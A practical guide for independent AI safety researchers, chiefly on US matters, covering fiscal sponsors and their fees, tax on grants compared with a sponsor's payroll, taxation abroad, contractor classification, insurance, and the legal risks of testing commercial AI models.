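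BERI's free help for university groups also belongs here, because the group remains part of its university. An independent researcher on a direct grant usually has much simpler needs. A few hours with an accountant may be enough, and the accountant doesn't need to specialize in AI safety.

### The providers compared

The table lists the terms that sponsors and directories had published by autumn 2026. SparkWell's terms date from its launch. The last column is a judgement about how each entry applies to someone who has a grant but no team.

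| Provider | Service | Whom it accepts | Fee | Countries | Lone researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Model A sponsorship | AI safety projects that live on grants or donations | Typically 5–10% of income | Most | Yes, named as a good fit |
| AI Alignment Foundation | Grants and sponsorship | Independent researchers, educational programmes, builders of research tools | Ask | Ask | Yes |
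| Beacon | Sponsorship and administrative support | Researchers on catastrophic risks | Ask | Ask | Probably |
| Convergence Analysis | Sponsorship | Work on AI safety, AI governance or existential risk that spends $100,000 or more a year | About 7% of spending | Ask; has worked with a team in Oxford | Only with a large enough grant |
| BERI | Operational support and sponsorship | University groups and other projects on existential risk | Free support for university groups; ask about sponsorship | Has worked in 15 | Possibly |
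| SparkWell | Sponsorship for 6 to 24 months | Nonprofit projects that plan to become organisations | 7% of income | Ask; has hosted a Brazilian project | Only a future founder |
| Rethink Priorities | Sponsorship with wide operational support | Projects that fit its mission and have or expect funding | From 14% | Many | Unlikely |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | General sponsorship | Charitable projects of all kinds | Ask | Worldwide | Possibly |
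| Impact Ops | Operations only | Organisations, including new ones | Ask | Ask | Unlikely |

Some of these sponsors are more clearly open to new projects than others. Rethink Priorities is accepting expressions of interest, Convergence is looking for programmes to host, and Ashgro invites enquiries from anyone unsure whether they fit. BERI is hiring to meet growing demand, and its new deputy director will help evaluate new projects. For SparkWell, Beacon, the AI Alignment Foundation and Players Philanthropy Fund, the only evidence is a listing in *Founder Toolkit*, which doesn't show whether they have room. The engineer should email several sponsors at once, before a funder's deadline forces her to choose.

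### Are the fees high?

According to OpenGrants' *What is fiscal sponsorship and when do you need it?*, US sponsors charge an average of 12% of a project's income for Model A and 7% for Model C. OpenGrants checked these figures on 11 August 2026 and credits them to a survey by other organisations. Most sponsors that specialise in AI safety charge less than the 12% average. On the engineer's $100,000, Ashgro would take $5,000 to $10,000, SparkWell $7,000 and Convergence about $6,500, compared with $12,000 at the average rate.

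Rethink Priorities is the exception among specialists, with a starting rate of 14%. If it applied that rate to her whole grant, the fee would be $14,000. The rate varies with what a project needs, and a team that would otherwise have to hire its own operations manager might save money by paying it. Generalists can charge as much. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* sets the fee at 15% for Model A projects that join after June 2026 and 10% for Model C.

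A low fee could mean that donors are covering the rest of the cost, and the fee might rise if they stopped. SparkWell had a grant from EA Funds to develop its resources. Ashgro, by contrast, says it pays for its operations team mainly out of fees, and its accounts make this plausible. In 2024 it spent about $352,000 on management and general administration, or 8% of its income, which is within the range of fees it charges. The comparison is rough, because some of that administration may have been the projects' own.

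A percentage fee on a small grant can also pay for little of the sponsor's work. The sponsor has to vet the applicant, draft an agreement and put her on payroll whether she brings $30,000 or $300,000. At 10%, the smaller grant brings in $3,000 for that work and a year of bookkeeping. Ashgro's tiers take grant size into account, but the published range doesn't show whether a small grant raises the rate or a simple one lowers it, so a researcher would need a quote to find out.

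### Who gets turned away?

Convergence requires a minimum of $100,000 a year and Educopia requires $150,000 in annual revenue, so a project funded only by the average LTFF grant, which was a little over $42,000, would not qualify for either. Ashgro has no comparable published minimum, which may matter more to most independent researchers than a few percentage points on the fee.

Sponsors turn away many applicants because they lack capacity. By the end of 2025 Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects. A serious applicant's odds were probably better than one in thirteen, because the form takes only five to ten minutes, some people may have sent it more than once, and others may never have found funding. But the programme has only five staff, and in 2024 Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects Expression of Interest* warned that there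 would be no capacity for new projects until about late September. Convergence also tells applicants that a refusal often reflects its capacity rather than the quality of their work.

BERI seems stretched too. It says its deputy director's job combines what would be five or six roles at a larger organisation, from accounting and cross-border compliance to direct support of researchers, which takes up about a third of the time. It expects to hire several more people within a year. Until then, a researcher who needs quick answers may want to ask who would handle her project and how many other projects that person handles.

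Commercial plans can also disqualify a project, because sponsors are charities. Anti Entropy has said that SparkWell can't directly support a for-profit company, though it may be able to sponsor the part of a venture that has a clear public benefit. It said no to the owner of a profitable startup who asked about help for a business that aimed to give at least 10% of its revenue to charity. A researcher who might later turn her software into a product should tell the sponsor before she signs, especially if the sponsor would own the code.

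A project must also fit the sponsor's purpose. Ashgro concentrates on AI safety, so a researcher who moved into pandemic prevention would do better with Convergence or BERI, which cover a wider range of existential risks. Rethink Priorities asks that projects fit its own mission. It told applicants for 2024 that it expects sponsored projects to follow its employment policies, including those on harassment and conflicts of interest.

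An applicant's country can also make it harder to get a sponsor. Miguel Saavedra, an independent AI safety researcher in Nicaragua, wanted a sponsorship agreement with Social Good Fund, a US sponsor, so that he could apply to funders that pay only through American charities. The sponsor required a US resident to sign as the project's representative. Saavedra asked on an online forum for a stranger to sign, and promised that the co-signer would have no financial liability or continuing duties. A representative's obligations depend on the agreement rather than on his promise, so anyone considering signing should read it first. A researcher in his position would do better to start with a sponsor that already pays people abroad.

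## Is it better to be paid directly or through a sponsor's payroll?

For a researcher in the United States, a direct grant usually leaves more money than a sponsor's payroll. Under the federal tax rules for 2026, the software engineer with $100,000 for a year of research would have about $71,700 to live on after tax and a health plan if the funder paid her directly, about $66,100 if a Model C sponsor passed the money on, and about $64,200 as a Model A sponsor's employee. These figures assume that her grant counts as self-employment income. If it counted as a fellowship instead, a direct grant would leave her about $79,600, so the tax category can matter as much as who pays her.

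### The $100,000 example

Suppose the engineer is single, has no other income and spends the whole award on her own pay. Both sponsors charge 8%. Her health plan costs $600 a month, or $7,200 a year, whoever buys it. This figure is illustrative, since real premiums depend on her age, state and plan. The example leaves out state income tax, retirement saving and an employer's smaller costs, such as state unemployment insurance.

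If the funder pays her directly, she owes self-employment tax, which pays for Social Security (the federal pension and disability scheme) and Medicare (health insurance mainly for older people). The rate is 15.3%, applied to 92.35% of net earnings, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 554, Self-employment tax*, so she owes $14,130 on $100,000. The Tax Adviser's *Social Security wage base and COLA announced for 2026* reports that the Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of earnings in 2026, so the cap doesn't lower her tax.

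She also owes income tax, which she can reduce with four deductions. She can deduct her health premium and half of her self-employment tax. The IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* also describes the premium as lowering the earnings on which she owes self-employment tax, but that relief came from a 2010 law and lasted one year, so the example ignores it. The standard deduction for a single person is $16,100 in 2026 (IRS, 2025).

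The fourth deduction, for qualified business income, lets self-employed people deduct up to 20% of their profit, but no more than 20% of their taxable income before the deduction. The second limit applies to the engineer, so she deducts $13,927. People in some professions lose the deduction above an income threshold, which Spidell's *IRS releases several inflation figures for 2026 tax year* (2025) puts at $201,750 for a single person.

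She then owes income tax on $55,708. The rate is 10% on the first $12,400, 12% on the next $38,000 and 22% on the rest, which comes to $6,968. She would normally pay the two taxes in quarterly instalments of just under $5,300.

A Model A sponsor takes its $8,000 fee and has $92,000 left. It uses that to pay for her health plan, her salary and the employer's share of payroll tax, which is 7.65% of the salary. The highest salary it can pay is $78,774. She pays another 7.65% in payroll tax, plus income tax. She owes no tax on the health plan, but as an employee she can't claim the deduction for business income.

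Under Model C the sponsor takes the same fee and grants her the remaining $92,000. She then goes through the same steps as for a direct grant.

| | Direct grant | Model A payroll | Model C grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sponsor fee at 8% | none | −$8,000 | −$8,000 |
| Health plan bought by the sponsor | none | −$7,200 | none |
| Employer's payroll tax | none | −$6,026 | none |
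| **Her profit or salary** | **$100,000** | **$78,774** | **$92,000** |
| Deduction for half of self-employment tax | $7,065 | none | $6,500 |
| Deduction for health premium | $7,200 | none | $7,200 |
| Standard deduction | $16,100 | $16,100 | $16,100 |
| Deduction for business income | $13,927 | none | $12,440 |
| **Taxable income** | **$55,708** | **$62,674** | **$49,760** |
| Self-employment tax, or employee's payroll tax | −$14,130 | −$6,026 | −$12,999 |
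| Income tax | −$6,968 | −$8,500 | −$5,723 |
| Health plan she buys herself | −$7,200 | none | −$7,200 |
| **Left to live on** | **$71,702** | **$64,248** | **$66,078** |

She keeps about $7,450 less through a sponsor's payroll than from a direct grant, mostly because of the sponsor's fee. If the sponsor charged nothing, she would keep about $69,500. The rest of the difference comes from the deduction for business income. Without that deduction, she would keep slightly less from a direct grant than through the payroll of a sponsor that charged no fee.

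### What would change the ranking?

If the money comes from a donor-advised fund, the engineer can't choose a direct grant and can only compare sponsors. A small difference in fees is then enough to change which option leaves her with more. At 5%, the bottom of Ashgro's usual range, a Model A payroll would leave her about $66,200, slightly more than Model C at 8%. At Rethink Priorities' starting rate of 14%, it would leave her about $60,300.

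Research expenses narrow the differences slightly. Suppose she spends $20,000 of the award on renting chips. She can deduct that cost from a direct grant before working out either tax, and a Model A sponsor would pay it before setting her salary, so the $20,000 isn't taxed under either route. The direct grant would still leave her about $6,300 more than the payroll. The two sponsored routes would leave her with amounts within $150 of each other.

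Health cover could make payroll the better option. If the sponsor's group plan cost $7,200 and the same cover cost her about $16,000 on her own, payroll and a direct grant would be worth the same to her. A healthy 28-year-old is unlikely to face such a gap, but a researcher with a family might, so she should get both quotes before deciding.

Payroll also generally comes with unemployment insurance, which could support her after the grant ends. This may be worth little to someone with several months of savings and a good chance of renewal. But someone who has just left a secure job to try research for a year could easily find it worth the $1,800 difference between Model A and Model C at the same fee.

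### Is a grant worth less than the same salary?

Steven Byrnes said in Wagner's thread that grant income was "considerably worse" for him than the same sum in wages, even before counting employer benefits. The deduction for business income helped, but not nearly enough to offset the payroll tax an employer would have paid. He added that the result might depend on income.

Under the 2026 rules, he is right that a grant is taxed more than a salary, though the difference is modest at the engineer's income. Leaving health cover aside, she would keep $79,180 of a $100,000 salary after federal tax and $77,635 of a $100,000 grant. On the grant, she would owe about $6,500 more in self-employment tax than an employee owes in payroll tax, but about $4,900 less in income tax. At $60,000 the gap is wider, about $2,400, because the deductions save less tax in a lower bracket.

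Benefits make a much bigger difference. If the $100,000 salary came with the $7,200 health plan, the employee would be about $7,500 ahead of the grantee, who has to buy her own.

Another respondent in the thread, River, agreed that the grant was worse for the researcher but pointed out that it also costs the funder less. By River's estimate, an employer who pays a $50,000 salary spends $75,000 to $100,000 in all, so the salary should be compared with a grant of that larger amount. Employers do spend more than the salary, but River's estimate looks high. With the engineer's health plan, a $100,000 salary costs the employer $114,850, about 15% more than the salary. A generous retirement plan, office space or a more expensive health plan would raise that figure.

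The engineer would need a direct grant of about $110,800 to match that salary and plan. Any grant between $110,800 and $114,850 would leave her better off than the job and cost the funder less. A Model A sponsor that charged 8% would need about $124,800 to pay her the same salary and benefits.

She should therefore put tax and health cover in her budget before she applies, when the amount is easiest to change. Ben Williamson, who had received three grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, guessed that its managers would happily pay an extra 10–20% if it made a grantee more productive and the project easier to sustain. The engineer's 11% is at the low end of that range.

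### When is a US research grant self-employment income?

Most AI safety grantees should expect to owe self-employment tax, though US law may allow an exception. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* warns that many countries will tax a grant that is the grantee's main income, typically as self-employment income. It links to guides for individual countries, but the US guide dates from January 2021.

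The exception comes from the U.S. Tax Court's *Marc W. Spiegelman v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1994). Spiegelman, a geophysicist, had won a one-year fellowship of $27,500 from Columbia University. He chose his own research topic and methods, and had no supervisor, office hours or teaching duties. Columbia had no right to his results. He paid income tax on the money, but the IRS demanded self-employment tax as well. The court ruled that he did not owe it. Columbia had not asked for any services in return, so the fellowship was not income from a trade or business.

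But a researcher who works without supervision can still owe self-employment tax. The court contrasted Spiegelman's fellowship with a 1957 IRS ruling about a researcher whose project no institution directed or controlled. A government foundation paid him a salary and kept rights in any patents. The IRS concluded that the foundation was mainly paying for his services, and that he owed self-employment tax.

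In *Harris He Wang v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014), the U.S. Tax Court considered the case of a Harvard doctoral student who received $35,700 for laboratory research at his father's company, which had a federal grant to develop heart disease treatments. Wang argued that his work was like the research graduate students do on grants. The court decided that he was an independent contractor because the company had paid him to do its research rather than his own. The opinion is not precedent, but it shows the limits of *Spiegelman*.

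The IRS applies a similar test to Fulbright awards, which the US government gives for study, research and teaching abroad. According to the IRS's *Fulbright grants*, a fellowship must support the recipient's study, training or research, must not pay for past, present or future services, and must benefit the recipient more than the funder. An award for lecturing fails this test because it pays for a service.

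A grant for a programmer to spend six months learning the methods of AI safety research would look much like Spiegelman's fellowship. If the funder ordered a particular dataset and wanted to own it, the payment would look like Wang's. The engineer's case falls between them. She proposed the project, and the funder receives no product. But the funder chose her because it wants the research done, and a mid-career professional may struggle to show that the work is mainly for her own training.

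An older case that the court relied on in *Spiegelman* could give the engineer some support. In 1954 the IRS argued that the Guggenheim Foundation, which funds scholars and artists, effectively adopted its fellows' projects as its own by selecting them for their expected results. The court rejected this and treated the award as a gift to help a person carry out their own project. Congress has since made such awards taxable for people who aren't studying for a degree, but the Tax Court still uses the reasoning to decide whether a grant pays for services.

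### What is fellowship treatment worth?

If the engineer's direct grant counted as a fellowship, she would owe no self-employment tax, but she would lose her business deductions, including those for business income and her health premium. Her income tax would rise to $13,170, and she would have $79,630 left after buying the health plan, about $7,900 more than if she were self-employed.

This advantage shrinks if the research is expensive, because a grantee who maintains that she isn't running a business probably can't deduct chip rental as a business expense. If the engineer spent $20,000 of the award on renting chips and couldn't deduct it, fellowship treatment would save her only about $2,800. At about $32,000 of expenses, it would save her nothing. Earnings subject to self-employment tax also count towards her future Social Security benefits, which partly offsets the tax.

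A funder's forms do not settle what tax a recipient owes. Columbia reported Spiegelman's fellowship as pay to a non-employee, but he still won. Wang's father wrote that his son should not pay self-employment tax, but the court ruled against Wang. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropologists, sends its US grantees no tax form but warns that they may still owe income tax.

The engineer should decide how to report the money before she files, and keep her application and grant agreement as evidence. In Block's *Tax reporting for fellowship awards*, a tax writer advised journalists not to report fellowships on Schedule C, the form self-employed people use for business profit, because reporting a $10,000 fellowship there could cost them $1,413 in needless tax. But the IRS may ask a grantee why she doesn't owe self-employment tax. George Washington University's *What are the tax considerations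 for postdocs?* mentions a template letter for researchers on one federal training grant who have to answer that question. An accountant's opinion on the grant agreement is probably worth paying for, since nearly $8,000 is at stake.

The category also affects when she owes the tax. Byrnes could spread his 26 months of pay over more than one tax year because he was self-employed and used accrual accounting. The IRS tells Fulbright grantees to report taxable payments in the year they receive them, even if a cheque arrives in December for work that starts in January. If the engineer received $200,000 in one year for two years of fellowship, she would owe about $10,400 more than if the funder paid $100,000 each year, so she should ask the funder to split the payment.

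### Why does the scholarship exemption rarely help?

Students often pay no tax on scholarships, but the same exemption does not cover an independent researcher's grant. The IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* requires the recipient to be a candidate for a degree at an educational institution, which an independent researcher is not. The recipient must also spend the money on tuition, compulsory fees, or the books, supplies and equipment that courses require, so even a degree candidate owes income tax on any part spent on rent and food.

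Before 1986, people who were not seeking a degree could also use the exemption, excluding up to $300 a month of a qualifying fellowship for up to 36 months. Congress then ended the exemption for them and limited it to the cost of education for degree students.

Enrolling in a course wouldn't solve the engineer's problem. If her grant allowed it and she spent $5,000 of it on tuition for a part-time degree, she might exclude that $5,000 from her taxable income, but not the rest. She would also need receipts. Wang, who was a degree candidate, lost the exemption on $10,167 of a separate fellowship because he couldn't show he had spent it on qualifying costs.

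### What have grantees found in other countries?

A direct grant can be worth far more in a country that exempts it from tax. Brazil exempts research grants that are donations, provided the results don't benefit the donor and the grant doesn't pay for services. The grantee in Brazil consulted a lawyer, who based his opinion on the agreement for an LTFF grant, which tied the money to the research but not to any service to the funder. The accountant for the grantee's own company had expected the grant to be taxable.

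The grantee assumed from this, and from tax-free stipends he had held elsewhere, that grants like his were probably exempt wherever doctoral or postdoctoral scholarships were. That assumption fails in Australia. According to the tax office's website, the exemption there required that the recipient study full-time at a school, college or university and that the scholarship be mainly for education. Jay Bailey, the Australian grantee, did not qualify because he was building his skills independently and was not enrolled anywhere.

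Linda Linsefors reported that Sweden's rules resembled Brazil's but also required the funder to pay the whole grant at once. A Swedish grantee who asked for monthly payments to make budgeting easier could therefore lose the exemption, whereas an American on a long fellowship may save tax by spreading payments out. Linsefors thought Swedes could call the tax agency instead of hiring an adviser.

In the United Kingdom, Williamson filed his taxes as self-employed, in line with the contractor status in his grant agreements. His arrangement is closest to the American example. He describes only what he did and doesn't cite a ruling on exemptions, so a British grantee with a different agreement might still ask whether one could apply.

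These accounts are from 2022, and each depends on the grantee's circumstances. Before relying on one, a grantee should ask the national tax authority (Receita Federal in Brazil, Skatteverket in Sweden, the Australian Taxation Office or HM Revenue and Customs in the UK) which rules apply in the current year. It helps to send the grant agreement and ask whether the exemption requires enrolment, whether the timing of payments matters and whether a duty to report results counts as a service.

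If the grant is tax-exempt, going through a sponsor's payroll is much more expensive than being paid directly. It would turn tax-free money into a taxable salary, and the sponsor would usually owe social security contributions as well. If the grant is taxable as self-employment income, the choice looks more like the engineer's choice.

Self-employed US citizens who live in another country usually still owe US self-employment tax, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule SE (Form 1040)* (2025). In 2026 they may be able to exclude up to $132,900 of foreign earnings from income tax, but the exclusion does not reduce self-employment tax. A self-employed American researcher who earned $100,000 abroad could owe no US income tax but still owe $14,130 in self-employment tax.

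The United States has agreements with 30 countries to prevent people from paying into two social security systems. Brazil, Sweden, Australia and the UK are on the list, so an American there would generally pay into only the local system. India and Nicaragua are not on the list.

A foreign citizen who works outside the United States normally has fewer US tax concerns. The University of Oregon's *Scholarship, Fellowships & Grants* explains that a nonresident doesn't owe US tax on a grant from sources outside the country. A grant from an American funder can count as foreign if it is for research abroad, because the location of the work matters. The funder may still ask her to complete a form certifying her foreign status, and she should do so before the payment date, because the funder may withhold tax if the form is missing.

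### How does a US sponsor pay someone abroad?

The simplest method is for the sponsor to contract with the researcher as an independent contractor. The researcher sends invoices, is paid by bank transfer and handles local taxes alone. Apart from the sponsor's usual fee, the main costs are transfer charges and currency conversion. If the engineer moved abroad and her sponsor charged 8%, nearly all of the remaining $92,000 could reach her before tax.

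The other method is to hire her through an employer of record in her own country. Code for Science & Society (CS&S), a US fiscal sponsor, uses a provider called Remote. One of Remote's local companies hires the worker, runs the payroll and arranges the benefits that local law requires. In the US, CS&S uses TriNet, which shares the role of employer with CS&S.

CS&S first estimates the cost based on the person's country and salary, and promises the estimate within one or two business days. The offer letter must state the salary in local currency. Remote then checks the person's documents and sets up the job, which takes a minimum time that varies by country. CS&S advises projects to add five business days to that minimum, and not to hire abroad if the start date is critical.

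Employers of record often charge a fixed monthly fee. At an illustrative $600 a month, the fee would take $7,200 a year from the engineer's fund. Remote's standard benefits cost CS&S's projects at most $113 a month as of September 2025, which would take up to another $1,356 a year. Of the $92,000 left after the sponsor's fee, about $83,400 would remain for her salary and the employer's social security contributions. In much of Europe those contributions are well above the American 7.65%, so her salary could be much lower than $83,400.

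In return she would get sick pay, holidays and a notice period under local law. A local employment contract may also help her get a mortgage, or permission to work in the country if she is not a citizen. Many independent researchers would still prefer the extra money, especially on a six-month grant, when much of the cost goes on setting up a job that soon ends.

Ending the job takes planning too. US employers can usually dismiss people at short notice, but many countries require a notice period and restrict the reasons for dismissal. CS&S wants at least two months' warning if a project's money is running out. It suggests a fixed-term contract that ends with the grant, where local law allows one. A sponsor that hired the engineer permanently on a one-year grant might owe her wages after the grant ran out.

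Employers of record don't operate everywhere. CS&S cannot use Remote's employment or contractor services for people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. In other countries, CS&S considers contractors case by case. If a sponsor offers to employ the engineer abroad, she should ask who pays the employer's contributions and whether the quoted sponsor fee covers the provider's charges.

### When is a contractor really an employee?

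Tax and labour authorities decide whether someone is a contractor by looking at the actual working relationship, not just at what the agreement calls them. If they decide that a sponsor misclassified an employee as a contractor, the sponsor may owe back taxes, unpaid wages or benefits, and penalties. In a Model A project the sponsor is liable, but it might try to recover the cost from the project's fund.

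California has one of the strictest tests. Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), in force since January 2020, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the organisation that pays them can prove all of the following:

- The worker is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- The work is outside the usual course of its business.
- The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

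Suppose the engineer lives in Oakland and a Model A sponsor wants to pay her as a contractor. She chooses her own experiments and hours, so the sponsor might prove the first point. The second is much harder to prove, because her research is legally one of the sponsor's own projects and carrying out such projects is what the sponsor does. The third is also doubtful if she has one grant, no clients and no business that existed before it. She would probably count as an employee, even if she preferred to be a contractor and had signed a contract saying she was one.

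An outside bookkeeper with a dozen clients would have a much better chance of qualifying as a contractor, because the sponsor's purpose is charitable research and the bookkeeper already runs a separate business. California exempts some occupations and business relationships from the three-part test and instead applies an older test that weighs control and other circumstances. A sponsor that thinks an exemption covers a researcher should confirm it with a California employment lawyer.

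The rule that applies generally depends on where the person works, so a sponsor registered in Delaware must follow California's rule when it hires there. The IRS uses a different test, which focuses on how much control the payer has over the work, so the engineer could be a contractor for federal tax and an employee under California labour law. Other countries have their own tests, and a foreign researcher who works full-time for one US sponsor for several years might also count as an employee under those.

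Sponsors routinely have to deal with these rules. BERI names AB 5 among the subjects its new deputy director should be ready to learn. An applicant who will live in California can ask a sponsor early whether it runs payroll there. If the sponsor offers only contractor status under Model A, she should find another sponsor or ask about Model C.

A true Model C grant avoids the AB 5 problem because the sponsor is supporting the engineer's own project, not buying her labour. But if the sponsor assigns her tasks or claims the results for its own use, the grant begins to look like pay for services, which would also weaken any claim that it is a fellowship.

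## What insurance and legal protection can an independent researcher get?

An American researcher on a direct grant can buy most of the insurance an employee gets, but not unemployment insurance. Legal protection is much harder to find if she tests companies' AI models without their permission.

Some policies protect the researcher herself, and others cover claims and injuries that arise from her work. The table shows the usual position in the United States. A researcher on a Model C grant is in the same position as someone on a direct grant.

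| Cover | Employee of a Model A sponsor | Researcher on a direct grant |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Group plan, if the sponsor offers one | Buys her own |
| Disability (replaces income during a long illness) | Sometimes a group policy | Buys her own |
| Unemployment | Usually, through a state scheme | None |
| Life | Sometimes a group policy | Buys her own |
| Workers' compensation (injuries at work) | The sponsor arranges it | Usually optional unless she hires someone |
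| General liability (injury to other people, damage to property) | The sponsor's policy | Buys her own |
| Professional liability (losses that others blame on faulty work) | The sponsor's policy, if it has one | Buys her own |
| Cyber (costs of a hack or data leak) | The sponsor's policy, if it has one | Buys her own |

### Buying health insurance

Self-employed Americans can buy a health plan on the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. In Wagner's thread, River, who had been self-employed for years, called this the easiest route.

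The benchmark plan, which is the second-cheapest in the middle, or "silver", tier, costs a 40-year-old an average of $625 a month in 2026, up from $497 in 2025. These figures come from *Marketplace Average Monthly Benchmark Premiums* by KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy. State averages range from $401 in New Hampshire to $1,299 in Vermont. If the software engineer with the $100,000 grant is 40 and lives in Oakland, the California average of $570 is a better guide. She would pay $6,840 a year, a little less than the $7,200 in the earlier pay comparison.

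She would also pay for much of her treatment until she reached the plan's deductible. The average deductible in 2026 is $5,304 for a silver plan without extra help for low earners, according to KFF's *How Will the Loss of Enhanced Premium Tax Credits Affect Older Adults?* It is $7,476 for a cheaper bronze plan and $1,722 for a gold plan. A bronze plan may suit a healthy researcher with savings but could be a bad choice for someone who needs regular treatment.

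Many buyers get a tax credit that lowers the premium. Congress made these credits more generous in 2021, but the increase expired at the end of 2025 (KFF, *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment*, 2026). Under the enhanced credits, people who earned more than four times the federal poverty level paid no more than 8.5% of their income for the benchmark plan. They now get no credit. For 2027 plans, the cut-off for a single person is an income of $63,840 (Sprung, *ACA marketplace 2027*, 2026).

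After deductions for self-employment tax and health premiums, the engineer's income is about $86,000, well above the cut-off. But she has lost very little, because the old cap would have limited her premium to about $7,300 a year, and the average benchmark plan for a 40-year-old costs $7,500. If her income were $70,000, the old cap would have saved her about $1,550 a year.

Older researchers have lost far more, because insurers in most states charge them higher premiums. KFF estimates that a 60-year-old with an income of $65,000 pays an average of $10,389 more a year. Researchers on small grants can still get a credit, but a smaller one. Before the change, KFF's *ACA Marketplace Premium Payments Would More than Double on Average Next Year* (2025) projected that someone with an income of $28,000 would pay $1,562 a year for the benchmark plan instead of $325.

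A grantee whose income is just above the cut-off may be able to get under it by contributing to a tax-deductible retirement account. Someone just below it may have to repay credits she has already received if she accepts a second grant late in the year.

Premiums will rise again in 2027 by an average of 13%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Affordable Care Act changes* (2026). That would bring the benchmark plan to about $706 a month. Some researchers will also have to change insurers. Cigna, for example, is leaving all 11 states where it sells marketplace plans, according to The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise, what to know* (2026).

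Enrolment for 2027 runs from 1 November to 15 January in most states, and until 31 January in California. People who lose an employer's plan at another time of year can normally enrol within 60 days. Winning a grant doesn't give them the same right, so the engineer should arrange her new plan when she leaves her job.

According to The Pulse of NH, from 2027 the only immigrants who can get the credits are permanent residents, certain Cuban and Haitian entrants, and people living in the United States under agreements with three Pacific island nations. A researcher on a temporary work visa would therefore pay full price even if their grant is small.

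In the United Kingdom, by contrast, residents don't need an employer or a private plan to get health care. The National Health Service, funded mainly through taxes, provides most treatment free of charge to both employees and self-employed people. However, a self-employed grantee can't get statutory sick pay, which is only for employees.

### Disability, unemployment and life insurance

Without disability insurance, a grantee who can't work for a year may have no income, and her funder may want unspent money back. The insurance is easy to overlook because a healthy researcher may never need it. River went without it while self-employed. Insurers usually base the amount of cover on past earnings, so a policy is generally easier to buy before leaving a salaried job than in the first month of a grant.

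Social Security also pays disability benefits, but only to people whose condition prevents substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. Workers qualify through their record of taxed earnings, and a grant treated as a fellowship doesn't add to that record.

A grantee can't buy a normal substitute for unemployment insurance. One respondent in Wagner's thread noted that US contractors were temporarily eligible for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Another suggested keeping a few months of savings and looking for new work about three months before the money runs out. Some states exempt very small charities, so even a sponsor's employee may need to check that she is covered.

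Life insurance mainly matters to people with dependants. River saw the choice of whether to buy it as an advantage of grants, since a grantee without dependants can spend the money on something else.

### Who pays if somebody sues?

Under Model A, a person with a claim against the project would sue the sponsor, and the sponsor's insurer would handle the claim if the policy covered it. The claimant could also sue the engineer personally. Employers' policies usually cover employees for their work but may exclude contractors. If the engineer is paid as a contractor, she should ask to be added to the sponsor's policy.

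According to its *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQs*, TSNE, a general US sponsor, charges 14% of a project's spending in the first year, which includes general liability insurance. It charges separately for workers' compensation and staff benefits. If an activity falls outside the standard liability policy, the project pays for extra cover. TSNE also gives general legal advice, but the project pays for any outside lawyers.

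An AI safety sponsor may have different terms. The engineer should ask for a certificate of insurance and check whether the policy covers professional and cyber claims. She should also ask whether her project would pay the deductible on a claim. A sponsor's projects often share one policy with a single limit, so a large claim against one of them could leave less coverage for the rest.

Some research is hard to insure through a sponsor. Because of the liability, TSNE rejects projects that do research on human subjects, unless they only collect and analyse data. A researcher who wanted to test whether a chatbot could change volunteers' beliefs might not qualify. TSNE also rejects projects with more than 20% of their staff outside the United States.

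On a direct grant, the engineer would need her own policies. If she works alone at home on published models and holds nobody's private data, she may reasonably decide to skip professional and cyber cover. She is more likely to need general liability insurance, because a landlord or event venue may require it. If she hires an assistant, she will usually have to buy workers' compensation insurance.

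An independent researcher might also consider setting up a company to limit her liability. A company can protect its owner from some business debts, but usually not from claims over her own mistakes. As River put it in Wagner's thread, incorporation protects you when someone else in your organisation does something stupid. So it would do little for a researcher with no colleagues.

### Legal risks of testing commercial models

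The engineer faces little legal risk if she downloads an open model and studies it within the terms of its licence. If she looks for safety flaws in a commercial chatbot, she is using a company's computers and has agreed to its terms of service.

An AI developer's terms of service are a contract, and they often forbid the testing an independent researcher wants to do. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that leading developers' policies barred researchers from jailbreaking models, or getting them to produce output their safeguards are supposed to block. A developer could close the researcher's account or sue her for breach of contract.

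Closing an account is easier than suing, so it is probably the greater risk. It could also seriously harm her work if she uses the same account for the rest of her research. Under Model A, the account may be in the sponsor's name, and a ban could then disrupt other projects. She should tell the sponsor about this kind of testing before she starts.

Anti-hacking law is a separate risk. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows civil lawsuits. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are allowed to access information don't break the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking terms of service is therefore less likely to be a crime in itself, though the court did not decide whether a contract can limit what access is authorised. A researcher who accesses private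 data or systems closed to her is in a much weaker legal position.

The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the policy may not protect someone who studies, say, whether a model deceives its users, because that isn't clearly a security flaw. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which helps organisations receive reports of flaws from outside researchers, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026). The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. Liability insurance may not help either, because it generally excludes deliberate wrongdoing.

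It is hard to tell how often researchers face legal threats. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed researchers for its September 2025 report. Nearly 70% reported safety or security threats, 60% had trouble getting data, and 85% called funding their biggest challenge, according to AoIR's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* (2025), an announcement by one of the Coalition's co-founders.

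These figures cover technology researchers in general, including people who study social media and children's mental health. "Independent" here means independent of the technology industry, so it can include professors. CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure* puts the sample at nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, but that total combines interviews, surveys and case studies. *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025) draws on members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, who may be more likely than other researchers to have had trouble. The 70% figure also doesn't separate legal threats from harassment or surveillance, so it can't show how likely an AI safety researcher is to be sued.

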